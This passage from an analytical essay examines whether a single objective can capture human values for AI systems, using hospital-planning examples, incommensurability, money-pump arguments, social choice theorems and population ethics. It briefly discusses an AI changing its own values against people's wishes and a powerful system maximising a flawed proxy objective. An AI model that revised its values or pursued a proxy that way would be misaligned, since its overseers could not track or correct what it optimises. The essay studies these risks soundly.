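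The second premise is that capable AI systems will avoid exploitation. Bales observes that company boards face fierce competition but still decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Two of three directors may prefer X to Y, a different two may prefer Y to Z, and another two may prefer Z to X. Boards presumably keep voting this way because outsiders seldom exploit the cycles or because voting has other advantages.

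Consistent preferences also give little protection against fraud or threats. Making an AI's preferences consistent takes effort that could go into improving it in other ways, and maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent distinguishes very many possible states of the world. Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation may push AI systems towards approximately maximising expected utility, mostly in situations where exploitation is likely.

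Even if both premises were true, they would tell us very little about how an AI would behave. The agent that paid three pence for its own apple may be consistent, despite appearances. Perhaps it values a banana now more than an apple now, a carrot a minute later more than a banana then, and an apple a minute after that more than a carrot then. Bales explains that when outcomes are described in this way, there is no cycle and the agent is maximising a utility function. The same method works for any behaviour. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out that even a robot that only twitches is maximising utility if its utility function gives 1 to each twitch and 0 to everything else.

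Utility functions can be this flexible because they can assign value to actions and whole histories as well as to the final state of the world. For example, a trading program that seeks profit but refuses every illegal trade can be a perfect maximiser if its utility function values those refusals. So an AI that maximises some utility function will not necessarily try to seize resources or ignore rules, and predicting that it will requires further assumptions about what it values. Bales suggests that evidence for such assumptions might come from studying current training methods, or from reasons to expect capable systems to have fairly simple goals.

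A utility function fitted to an agent's past behaviour also doesn't help people decide what the agent should do. Whether the hospital chooses plan A or plan D, some function gives that plan the highest score, so even a mistake would count as the best choice. To guide a decision, people need a score that they can defend before they know what the agent will choose, and that could show the choice to be wrong.

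This flexibility makes it too easy to claim that one number can express any trade-off. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is more informative if people decide what counts as an outcome before checking whether their preferences are consistent. The hospital's managers did this when they compared whole plans, and their preferences could have turned out to be inconsistent.

Trade-offs alone therefore do not rule out a perfect objective, because a conflict between two aims does not by itself break any of the axioms. Ruling one out would require showing that the right preferences break at least one axiom. The most doubtful is completeness, which requires that any two outcomes can be compared. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function cannot encode goals that leave some outcomes incomparable. Suppose two doctors disagree about plans B and C, and neither plan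 is better, but they are not equally good either. Any single score would impose a ranking or a tie that the doctors' values do not support.

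## Whether conflicting values have a correct exchange rate

A score can use any exchange rate between usefulness and safety, but there may be no correct one. If a point of safety is worth one point of usefulness, the hospital's plan B beats plan C by 13 to 12. If it is worth two, C beats B by 21 to 19. A perfect objective for the hospital would need the right rate, and many philosophers think some choices don't have one.

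### Many values and one scale

Value monists believe that only one thing is good for its own sake, such as happiness. Value pluralists believe that several things are, as Frankena's list in section 1 suggests. Pluralists can still accept that values have exchange rates. Apples and oranges differ in kind, but a shopper may still prefer three apples and four oranges to five apples and two oranges. Wang (2025) uses a similar example in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* to argue that whether someone can rank two bundles depends on their preferences, not on how apples relate to oranges.

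Section 1 used "incommensurable" to describe values, but Wang uses it to describe options. Wang calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. A plainer word for such options is "unranked".

Philosophers disagree about how unranked options relate to each other. Some say they are incomparable, meaning that no comparison of their overall value holds. Ruth Chang says many of them are comparable but on a par, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In *Human in the Loop!*, she describes such options as very different in quality but in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

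Monism offers the simplest case for a correct exchange rate. If usefulness and safety matter only because they make people happy, the better plan is the one that produces more happiness. But even monism does not guarantee a rate, because a monist still has to compare a short, intense pleasure with a long, mild one, and there may be no exact rate between intensity and duration.

Pluralists can also believe in a common scale, and the best argument for one is that people often compare very different values easily. Wang's example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. This choice is easy, but it would be hard if the values were too different to compare. Governments also put a price on reducing the risk of death when they decide how much to spend on safer roads.

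Each of these easy comparisons only puts a limit on the exchange rate, and many such limits can still leave a range of possible rates. A road agency that will spend up to £2 million to prevent one death has chosen a rate, but another agency could choose £3 million without obviously making a mistake.

Some pluralists, including Michael Stocker, appeal to regret. Someone who takes £20 instead of £10 has no reason to regret the £10, because the £20 can do everything the £10 could. But if the hospital's managers choose B, they can reasonably regret the 3 extra points of safety that C offered, even if they are sure B was the right choice. Their regret seems to make sense only if safety has a value that usefulness cannot replace. Monists can reply that people also regret missing one happy evening for the sake of a happier one.

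Even if the argument from regret succeeds, it supports only pluralism. The managers regret a loss in one part, but they also think B was better overall, so they must think the plans can be ranked.

### The small-improvement argument

A better argument against a complete ranking starts from a choice between careers. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, gives the example of becoming a commercial lawyer or a philosopher. Suppose that someone has thought hard about both careers and finds neither better. The argument then runs as follows:

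1. Law is not better than philosophy, and philosophy is not better than law.
2. Law with an extra £500 a year is better than law without it.
3. Law with the extra £500 is still not better than philosophy.
4. If law and philosophy were equally good, anything better than law would also be better than philosophy.

So the two careers are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are unranked. Elliott Thornley gives a similar pair of cases in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). Adding a dollar to one of two pots of ten dollars makes it the better pot, but adding a dollar to a Fabergé egg may not make it better than a long-lost wedding album.

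The argument is valid, so critics have to reject one of its premises. One reply is that either law or philosophy may be slightly better, but nobody can tell which. Wang answers that some choices would stay hard even with perfect information about the results. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student must either join the Free French forces or stay with his mother. He could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer, and still not find either option better.

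This answer is not decisive, because a student who knows the consequences could still not know how much they matter. Wang acknowledges that a minority of philosophers take this view and does not try to refute it.

Another reply is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. John Broome defends this view in *Incommensurateness is Vagueness* (2022) and earlier work. As the raise for lawyers grows from £500 to £500,000, law eventually becomes better than philosophy, but no particular pound seems to make the difference. Suppose that for some middle range of raises, it is simply false that either career is better. Just above that range, it would still be false that philosophy is better, but not quite false that law is. Broome argues that if law has even that much more claim to be better, then it is better, which would make the boundary sharp. So if the boundary is blurred, it must be indeterminate throughout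 the middle range which career is better. Some philosophers reject the step from having more claim to be better to actually being better, and the question remains open.

If there is a correct exchange rate and people are ignorant of it, someone designing an objective can get it wrong. For example, a hospital that chose B when a point of safety was really worth two points of usefulness would lose 2 points out of 21. If "better" is vague, or if the options are on a par or incomparable, there is no exact rate for the designer to get wrong.

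### Choosing from the frontier

The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, a value pluralist, held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, uses Berlin's view to argue that no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. Better information would not help, because on this view there are no correct weights to discover.

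One response is to keep separate scores and a Pareto frontier instead of a single total. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because an AI eventually has to act. For example, a system that moderates online posts has to balance free expression, safety, accuracy and cultural sensitivity, and it still has to either remove a post or leave it up. To choose one option from the frontier, an AI needs weights, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. Weights bring back the common measure that Berlin rejected. Spizzirri thinks that choosing arbitrarily means giving up the claim that the AI is aligned with human values, and that asking people about every decision is impractical.

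Spizzirri is right that a frontier does not determine which option to choose, but it is less clear that choosing arbitrarily is a failure of alignment. Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose account Wang adopts, say that two options are unranked when it is permissible to prefer either one. Suppose the hospital could reasonably value a point of safety at anything from one to two points of usefulness. The table gives each plan's total at both ends of that range.

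| Plan | Total if a point of safety is worth 1 | Total if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 13 |
| B | 13 | 19 |
| B with half a point more usefulness | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| C | 12 | 21 |
| D | 10 | 15 |

B and C are unranked because B is better at one end of the range and C is better at the other. Adding half a point of usefulness to B doesn't change this, so the plans pass the small-improvement test. Plan A is worse than both throughout the range, so picking it would be a mistake even though it is on the Pareto frontier. An arbitrary pick from the whole frontier could therefore be badly wrong. Picking arbitrarily between B and C avoids this risk, because no available plan is better than either of them.

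A single score can also lead to acceptable choices here. If one available plan ranks below another at every reasonable rate, it also ranks below it at whichever reasonable rate the designers choose, so an AI that maximises a score with that rate will never pick it. The score will wrongly rank B above C or C above B when neither is better, but the resulting choice is still permissible.

Arbitrary choices are riskier when an AI makes many of them separately. Suppose it gives up 1.9 points of usefulness for 1 point of safety in one ward, which is acceptable if a point of safety is worth 2 points of usefulness. In another ward, it gives up 1 point of safety for 1.1 points of usefulness, which is acceptable if a point of safety is worth 1 point of usefulness. Together, the two decisions lose 0.8 points of usefulness and gain no safety, so they leave the hospital worse off at every reasonable rate.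 Using the same rate in both wards would avoid the loss.

If the AI uses a fixed rate, such as always valuing safety at 1, every close decision goes the same way, and the patients who would have gained from a different rate lose each time. Choosing at random would spread those losses more evenly. Neither method is obviously better, and the hospital may have good reasons to want people to make the choice.

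### Hard choices for AI agents

Wang argues that current AI agents can neither recognise nor resolve hard choices, which are choices between unranked options. The failure to recognise them is the identification problem. An agent that maximises a weighted sum always scores one option higher or scores the two equally. An agent that lists the Pareto frontier includes both options, but it would also include both the cake and the prevention of the Holocaust. It cannot tell a hard choice from an easy one or from a tie.

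Wang's example of the second method is the allocation of donated livers in the United States. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients more equal access, but takes more time and money. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of allocation rules, plotted the frontier, and left policymakers to choose among the rules on it. The method eliminated inferior rules but could not determine whether the remaining rules were unranked or equally good, or whether some were clearly better than others.

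Measuring an agent's hesitation would not help either. If a model assigns a 50% probability to each of two actions, this may reflect missing information or a judgement that they are equally good. Language models can describe a choice as hard, and often explain why. Wang does not count this as recognising a hard choice, because the model is predicting text and has no stake in the objectives it describes. That view is disputable for agents that act on their own outputs. But such a description is at best weak evidence that the options are unranked, since people also call a choice hard when they are unsure which option is better.

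Wang thinks the identification problem causes three difficulties for alignment:

- Blockage: if human values have no precise exchange rates, people cannot accurately give those values to an agent that needs precise rates. This would be true even if every expert agreed about the values, since they could all agree that many different weights are acceptable.
- Untrustworthiness: if Sartre's student had found his choice easy, people would have thought there was something wrong with him. They may also distrust an AI that never finds a choice hard.
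- Unreliability: a traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it while deciding. An AI that learns only from the choice cannot tell which.

Untrustworthiness is the least convincing of these, because it concerns how people feel about an AI's decisions rather than whether the decisions are good. Wang also notes that people have long let ordinary software make decisions without expecting it to find any of them hard.

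Unreliability is a more practical problem, and the way developers collect data makes it worse. As *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out, developers usually make people choose between two answers without letting them say the answers are incomparable. Suppose half the raters pick plan B and half pick plan C because they can't rank the plans. A model trained on their choices would probably learn that the plans are equally good. It would then prefer B after any small improvement to it, even though the raters would still find the choice hard.

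Letting raters mark options as incommensurable would help only if they could distinguish incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty. Wang doubts most people could do this reliably, and thinks it would be undemocratic to rely on a few experts who could.

Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of scoring models that each use slightly different weights. If all the models score the same option higher, the agent prefers it. If they all score two options as equal, the agent is indifferent. If their rankings differ, the choice is hard. With one model for each column of the table above, the ensemble would reject A and D and flag the choice between B and C as hard. Engineers also use multiple sets of weights when they think one set is correct but do not know which, whereas Wang assumes that no single set is correct.

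The ensemble's simplicity suggests that the identification problem comes from how people have designed agents, not from a limit on what AI can do. Wang has not tested it and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model. Someone must also decide which weights are reasonable. If the upper limit were 1.3 instead of 2, B would beat C throughout the range and the hard choice would disappear. With the ensemble, designers no longer have to find one exact rate, but they must set two exact limits, which may be just as hard to justify.

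Even an agent that recognised a hard choice would face what Wang calls the resolution problem. Resolving a hard choice means deliberating until one has a preference. Sartre's student could do this by deciding what kind of person to be, but not by flipping a coin, which would pick an option without giving him a preference. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI revise its own objectives in this way. Systems that modify their own reward models still follow learning rules that people designed.

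It might be unwise to build an AI that can settle a hard choice by changing what it values. It might change its values in ways that people do not want, and its objectives would be harder to track. People may also want to reserve some choices between values for themselves. Wang reaches no verdict, but sees one possible reason for building such agents. If an AI could ever be accountable for its choices, it would have to make them by deliberating and not at random.

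Chang wants people to resolve hard choices instead. *The Parity Model*, published by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project by Chang and engineers to design systems that flag a hard choice and ask for human input. A hiring system, for example, would rank most candidates but refer two who were on a par to the hiring committee. The committee would decide which values mattered most, and its decision would also change how the system ranked later candidates. The one-year project uses simplified models, so it cannot yet show how well the design would work in a real organisation.

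At the hospital, the system would present B and C to the managers, who might commit to valuing a point of safety at no less than 1.5 points of usefulness. C would then beat B at every exchange rate in the remaining range. The commitment would give the managers a reason to choose C, but it would not show that C had been better all along.

Chang argues that two options being on a par never by itself makes it permissible to flip a coin between them, although the need to save time might. Wang disagrees, since flipping a coin between Lisbon and Barcelona seems fine. In practice the two views often lead to the same result. A self-driving car may face many hard choices in an hour, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous, so on either view the car could choose for itself. A hospital choosing a five-year plan has time to ask its managers.

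### Trades that exploit an unranked pair

If an AI's preferences leave some options unranked, a trader might be able to exploit it. Suppose the hospital's AI holds plan B and has no preference between B and C. A trader offers to swap B for C, and the AI accepts. The trader then offers to swap back for a £1 fee. The fee is too small to make keeping C the better option, so the AI may accept again. If it does, it has paid £1 for a plan it already had.

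Thornley points out that the AI's preferences don't require it to accept both swaps. It could follow a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it had given up B, it would refuse B with a fee and keep C.

Johan Gustafsson objects to such rules in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). By the time of the second swap, the AI can no longer keep B for free, so that option is a sunk cost and only the options still available should matter. Gustafsson thinks a rational agent would instead refuse the first swap as a precaution, because accepting it might lead to a loss and could not lead to anything better than B. He then describes a series of offers that exploits this caution:

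| Offer | What happens if the AI accepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps B and pays £1 |
| 2 | It keeps B and pays £2 |
| 3 | It gets C for free |
| 4 | It gets C and pays £1 |

The trading ends when the AI accepts an offer, and if it refuses all four, it keeps B for free. The AI knows this in advance, so it works backwards from the last offer. Offer 4 is C with a £1 fee, which is unranked against B, so the AI might accept or refuse it. Refusing offer 3, which is C for free, therefore risks ending up with C and a fee, so the AI would accept offer 3. Offer 2 is B with a £2 fee, and refusing it would lead to C for free. Those two outcomes are also unranked, so the AI might pay the £2. To avoid that risk, it accepts offer 1 and pays £1 to keep B, which it could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

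Thornley's rule prevents this loss too. The AI would not accept C with a fee after it had refused C for free, and it would not pay £2 for B after it had refused to pay £1. It could then refuse the first offer without risking anything worse than paying £1, and keep B by refusing the rest.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a rational agent may take past options into account. Ignoring sunk costs is usually good advice because people who factor them into their decisions tend to end up worse off. Here, though, the AI loses £1 because it ignores the past. Gustafsson is also arguing about what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking what capable AI systems will do. Developers could give an AI a record of the options it has refused, and a system that loses money without such a record has a good reason to keep one.

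Thornley shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows what offers are coming and can work backwards from them. Without that foresight, an agent can face a choice where the rule forbids every option. For example, an AI that had swapped B for C might unexpectedly lose C and have to choose between B with a £1 fee and B with a £2 fee. Both are worse than the plan it gave up, so the rule forbids both. Thornley replies that a loss in such a case comes from the agent's ignorance, not its preferences.

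An even simpler rule is to swap only for something strictly better. A comment on *Why not subagents* points out that an AI following this rule can miss improvements. If it could swap B for C and then C for an improved version of B, it would refuse the first swap because C isn't strictly better than B, and never get the improved B.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* sets out a more formal rule, under which an agent considers whole plans instead of single swaps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that this rule protects agents with incomplete preferences from such exploitation. They add that many decision theorists do not require complete preferences, only that someone could fill the gaps without creating a contradiction. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also holds that rationality does not require completeness.

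One reader of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that, after its first choice, an agent following Petersen's rule acts as if its preferences were complete. Something similar happens under Thornley's rule. An AI that has swapped B for C refuses to pay to swap back, just as it would if it preferred C. But if it had started with C and swapped it for B, it would refuse to pay to get C back. A ranking fitted to its behaviour would reflect the order in which the offers arrived, so it would be a poor guide to what the AI or its designers value.

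Incomplete preferences still raise difficulties for an agent that is protected from exploitation. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent with incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both of two plausible principles. One is the independence axiom from section 5. The other, negative dominance, allows an agent to prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

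Plans E, F and G from section 5 show how the two can conflict. Suppose it is reasonable to weight usefulness over safety 3:1, and also reasonable to weight safety over usefulness 3:1. E scores 30 and 10 under those weights, F scores 10 and 30, and G scores 16 under both, so neither E nor F is better than G. But a coin flip between E and F averages 20 under both weights. The usual theory of incomplete preferences, which keeps independence, therefore ranks the coin flip above G, even though the AI knows that neither plan is better than G. An agent that maximises a single expected score never has this problem, because a lottery can average more than 16 only if at least one of its outcomes scores more than 16.

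## Combining the values of many people

Even if each person's values formed a complete ranking, a single objective would still have to serve people who disagree. A neutral objective would do so without favoring one side in any dispute. The economist John Harsanyi published the most encouraging result in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

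### Adding up utilities

Harsanyi's theorem concerns a fixed group of people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out three conditions:

- The ranking of options for each person satisfies the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms from section 5.
- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- If one option is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

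The options include lotteries. Under these conditions, the overall ranking must match a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, with every weight positive.

Suppose one treatment plan gives a patient a utility of 10 and a second patient 0, another plan does the reverse, and a third gives both patients 5. A coin flip between the first two plans is worth 5 to each patient, the same as the third plan, so the coin flip and the third plan must be equally good overall. But the overall value of a coin flip is the average of the values of its two outcomes. The equal outcome must therefore be worth the average of the two unequal ones, with no extra value for being equal. The same reasoning applies to every other mixture, so the only way to combine the patients' utilities is a weighted sum.

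If the third plan instead gave each patient only 4, both would prefer the coin flip. An AI that scored each outcome by the utility of the worse-off patient would choose the third plan anyway, because it would score the coin flip 0 and the third plan 4. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues on these grounds that any alternative to adding utilities could lead an AI to make a choice that is bad for everyone.

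However, the coin flip is certain to leave one patient with nothing, so people who value equality for its own sake may reject the third condition. The economist Peter Diamond objected to the second condition instead. He thought it fairer to flip a coin for a benefit than to give it to one person outright, even if the two possible outcomes are equally good, but the independence axiom rules out that preference.

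People who accept all three conditions still have to choose the weights. Suppose a surgeon, a nurse and an accountant must agree on one of the hospital's plans. The surgeon wants the most useful system, the nurse wants a balance, and the accountant likes plan B least because it requires a doctor to approve every recommendation. The table gives each person's utilities, with 10 for the favourite plan and 0 for the least favourite.

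| Plan | Surgeon | Nurse | Accountant | Sum | Sum with the accountant counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| B | 9 | 10 | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

Giving everyone a scale from 0 to 10 assumes that all three have the same amount at stake. The accountant may hardly care which plan wins, while plan A could make the nurse's job unbearable. Asking them about gambles would not reveal this difference, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary.

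*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that the theorem does not require equal weights either. Harsanyi argued for equal weights separately, by imagining an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being each member of society. The observer still has to compare being the nurse under plan A with being the accountant under plan B. The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but concluded that they would favour the worst-off.

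Many economists reject comparisons of utility between people. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends them, partly by using Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice. Counting each such increase equally would give everyone a common unit, but it would give more weight to people who notice finer differences.

Another dispute is about what the theorem adds up. Suppose a patient prefers five more years of life for certain to an even chance of twelve years or none. Her utility for five years is then more than half her utility for twelve. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argue that this kind of utility may differ from well-being, since her choice might show only that she is cautious. Greaves replies that "well-being" never had a meaning precise enough for it to be a separate fact about her. On that view, Harsanyi made the word precise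 rather than confusing two quantities.

Harsanyi's theorem allows a single objective to serve many people, and there may be a correct set of weights. But anyone who chooses the weights has to judge how much each person's gains matter, and those people may dispute that judgement.

### Using rankings alone

The hospital could try to avoid comparing utilities by asking only for rankings. The surgeon ranks the plans A, B, C; the nurse ranks them B, C, A; and the accountant ranks them C, A, B. The surgeon and accountant prefer A to B, the surgeon and nurse prefer B to C, and the nurse and accountant prefer C to A. Whichever plan the hospital picks, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

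Majority voting does not always produce such cycles. The economist Duncan Black proved that it would produce a ranking if each person had a favourite balance of usefulness and safety and liked plans less the further they were from it. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, observes that three rankings like these cannot fit that pattern. In this example, the accountant does not fit it because they prefer both extremes to the compromise.

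Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other voting rule would always work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives his conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule can handle any set of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
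- Non-dictatorship: no single person's strict preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of voters greater than one.

Majority voting fails the second condition, and the Borda count, another common method, fails the fourth. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three people rank the plans A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the last two people moved C to the bottom, A would beat B by 8 to 7, even though nobody had changed how they ranked A against B. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites work showing that training on human feedback implicitly combines preferences by a Borda rule, so a similar problem can affect language models.

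If a neutral objective must meet Arrow's conditions, his theorem shows that it cannot be built from people's rankings alone. The theorem does not cover rules that use how strongly people feel, measured in utilities that can be compared between people. In the first table, the surgeon loses only 1 point if B is chosen instead of A, while the nurse gains 10. Adding these numbers ranks all the options without a cycle or a dictator, but it requires deciding how much weight each person gets, which Harsanyi left open.

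*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) presents negotiation as another way to avoid Arrow's result. In 600 debates, pairs of AI agents with different ethical instructions discussed how to share scarce resources among eight patients. In several cases, neither agent's first proposal met the paper's fairness standards, but their final agreement did. This is useful evidence that negotiation can improve an allocation, but negotiation avoids Arrow's result only because an agreement about one case does not have to fit into a consistent ranking of every option.

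Sen proved that no rule can always respect unanimous preferences while letting at least two people each decide a private matter, even if people's utilities can be compared. In his example, a prude and an enthusiast have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the enthusiast read it. The enthusiast would most like the prude to read it, and would least like it to go unread. If each decides whether he himself reads it, the enthusiast will read it and the prude won't, even though both would prefer the prude to read it instead.

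*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies this theorem to human feedback. A rater may care about a particular definition of harmlessness, such as avoiding certain stereotypes, but a rule that always follows unanimous preferences can guarantee at most one person a say over such private matters. An objective must therefore sometimes override either a unanimous preference or someone's say over a private matter.

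### Futures with different people

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that the same people exist whatever happens. Population ethics is the study of how to compare futures that contain different people or different numbers of people. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) suggests that Arrow's theorem may not constrain AI systems, but argues that impossibility theorems in population ethics are a practical problem for them.

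The simplest theorem he discusses comes from the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Consider four possible worlds, where a welfare of 0 means that a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it:

| World | People | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1,000 | 100 each |
| X | 200,000 | 101 each for 1,000 people, 1 each for the rest |
| Y | 200,000 | 2 each |
| Z | 200,000 | 3 each |

X seems at least as good as W, because the original people are better off and everyone added has a life worth living. Y seems at least as good as X, because it is perfectly equal and raises total welfare from 300,000 to 400,000. Z is better than Y, because everyone is better off. These three judgements imply that Z is better than W. But many people think that the excellent lives in W are at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, including those in Z. The four judgements cannot all be true.

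Some familiar objectives avoid the contradiction by rejecting one of the judgements that produce it. Maximising total welfare ranks Z above W, because Z's total is 600,000 and W's is 100,000. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. Maximising average welfare ranks W above X, because the average falls from 100 to 1.5, even though the original people gain and the newcomers have lives worth living.

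Combining the total and the average doesn't help. A score that adds 10,000 times the average to the total puts W ahead of Z, by 1.1 million to 630,000. But a version of Z with a million people would score about 3 million, more than W. Eckersley likewise points out that even with weights that seem sensible for today's population, the average could become almost irrelevant in a much larger one.

This conflict arises even with exact, comparable welfare scores, so the information that avoids Arrow's theorem does not resolve it. No objective can be neutral among all four judgements. One of them may be false, in which case a correct ranking could exist, but which one to give up is a contested moral question.

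Eckersley argues that even if no hospital ever has to choose among W, X, Y and Z, the same tensions already affect smaller decisions. An AI that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money has to weigh some people's length of life against other people's quality of life and fertility. Moving money from intensive care to fertility treatment changes who will exist. A hospital's objective might break one of the principles only in cases that never arise, but the problem is more serious for a powerful AI whose decisions shape whole populations. Any complete ranking that such an AI learned from people would still have to break a principle, so learning the objective would not solve the problem.

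### Uncertainty in the objective

Eckersley proposes two ways to build uncertainty into the objective. In the first, the AI could leave some pairs of worlds unranked, as in section 6. It would have to do this for at least two of the four comparisons, because if it left only W and Z unranked, the other three would imply that Z is better than W.

Alternatively, the AI could assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every such ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the principles' individual chances of being broken add up to at least 100%. At least one principle then has a 25% or greater chance of being broken. In general, with a cycle of n principles, at least one has a chance of 1/n or more of being broken.

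The drawback is that the AI may not know what to do. Eckersley lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, and looking for a better option, and admits that none is ideal. Doing nothing can break a principle, and a person who is asked faces the same conflict. If the AI has probabilities for which option is best, it could act when one is clearly more likely and ask for supervision otherwise. Someone would still have to decide how large the margin should be.

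Averaging the scores from different moral theories, weighted by their probabilities, does not help either, because it produces a single score and therefore another complete ranking that breaks one of the principles. Uncertainty thus lets an AI avoid committing to one side of the dispute, but the AI will sometimes have no answer.

### Whether people would come to agree

These problems would matter less if people eventually agreed. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for coherent extrapolated volition, the "CEV" in the forum post's title, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues reject the assumption that rational people would converge on a single ethics under ideal conditions.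 Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they present the essay as their own opinion.

Leibo and colleagues' main evidence is that some disagreements persist despite more education, information and time to think. Cultures differ, for example, on whether fairness means equal shares, help according to need, reward for effort or respect for rank. Cultures also differ on what counts as a good argument, so more argument may not settle these disagreements. Leibo and colleagues think people live together mainly because courts, legislatures and customs manage their conflicts, and that imposing one vision of the good risks coercion.

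Leibo and colleagues would therefore give AI systems access to local context, let communities shape the systems they use, keep updating those systems through feedback, and divide authority among users, developers and regulators. For example, a joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant might be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. This approach works well for differences in manner, but is less helpful when communities make incompatible demands of each other. They also want communities to respect broader social limits, which someone has to set.

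Persistent disagreement is only limited evidence that people's values would not converge under ideal conditions, because nobody has observed people reasoning under those conditions. Leibo and colleagues treat convergence as an optional assumption and do not claim to have disproved it. If they are right, people will keep contesting any shared objective, but that would not by itself prove that every objective is wrong.

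The research organisation Forethought also doubts that most people's values will converge. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that people now agree on goods such as health largely because health helps with almost any aim. With far more powerful technology, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants to maximise preference satisfaction might try to create very different lives. Even if there are objective moral truths, people may find them too strange to act on. Without such truths, people who start from different values have little reason to reach exactly the same conclusions.

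Forethought is more hopeful about trade. If most people want a comfortable version of ordinary life and a minority wants to create as much welfare as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A group that values bliss and a group that values wisdom could instead create one society with plenty of both. Neither bargain requires a common objective, and if only a small minority held the correct moral view, they could still achieve much of what they value.

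Trade achieves less when each group wants as many resources as possible and one group's best use of them is almost worthless to the other. It can also go badly wrong. Someone who cares nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat them to extort concessions from someone who cares about them. A small elite might include nobody with the correct view, and a majority could ban what a minority values most. The terms of any bargain also depend on each side's power and on what would happen without a deal. Bargaining power then determines how much each side's values count, as Harsanyi's weights do, and is no more neutral than those weights.

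### Negotiated norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want people to negotiate about what each AI system should do in its role, instead of combining all their preferences into one objective. They argue that adding up stated preferences may fail to track people's welfare, is too hard to compute, and gives people a reason to misstate what they want. For instance, the surgeon could exaggerate how bad plan C would be to help plan A.

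At the hospital, staff and patients might agree that the AI must protect medical records and ask a doctor before changing a dose. The surgeon could accept the second rule to avoid lawsuits, and the nurse could accept it to protect patients, without either adopting the other's values. An AI that schedules deliveries could follow different norms.

People disagree about negotiation too, such as who counts as a stakeholder and what happens if the talks fail. Future people cannot take part, so others would have to decide how to represent them. Norms also leave many choices open. A hospital might follow every rule and still have to choose between a treatment schedule that helps the sickest patients and one that helps more patients overall. It could ask a doctor to choose each time or agree on an objective for such cases, but that objective would again need weights.

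## What full maximisation does when the objective is slightly wrong

Suppose the hospital's staff and patients settled every dispute about weights and agreed on a score that ranked all outcomes correctly. They would still have to give that score to an AI system, and if they couldn't write all of it down, they would have to use a proxy, an objective that stands in for the true one. Schools, for example, try to raise test scores because education is hard to measure, and governments try to raise GDP as a proxy for welfare. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

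Yudkowsky made a stronger claim in 2009, known as value fragility, that a powerful system maximising a slightly altered version of human values will produce a world worth almost nothing by the original values. Whether this is right depends on how the altered version differs from the original and which outcomes the system can reach.

### Leaving something out

The simplest error is to omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which people want more of. The proxy objective includes only some of them. Every attribute has a minimum value, and raising any attribute uses more of a fixed supply of resources. The system moves the world towards the highest proxy score, always staying within that supply.

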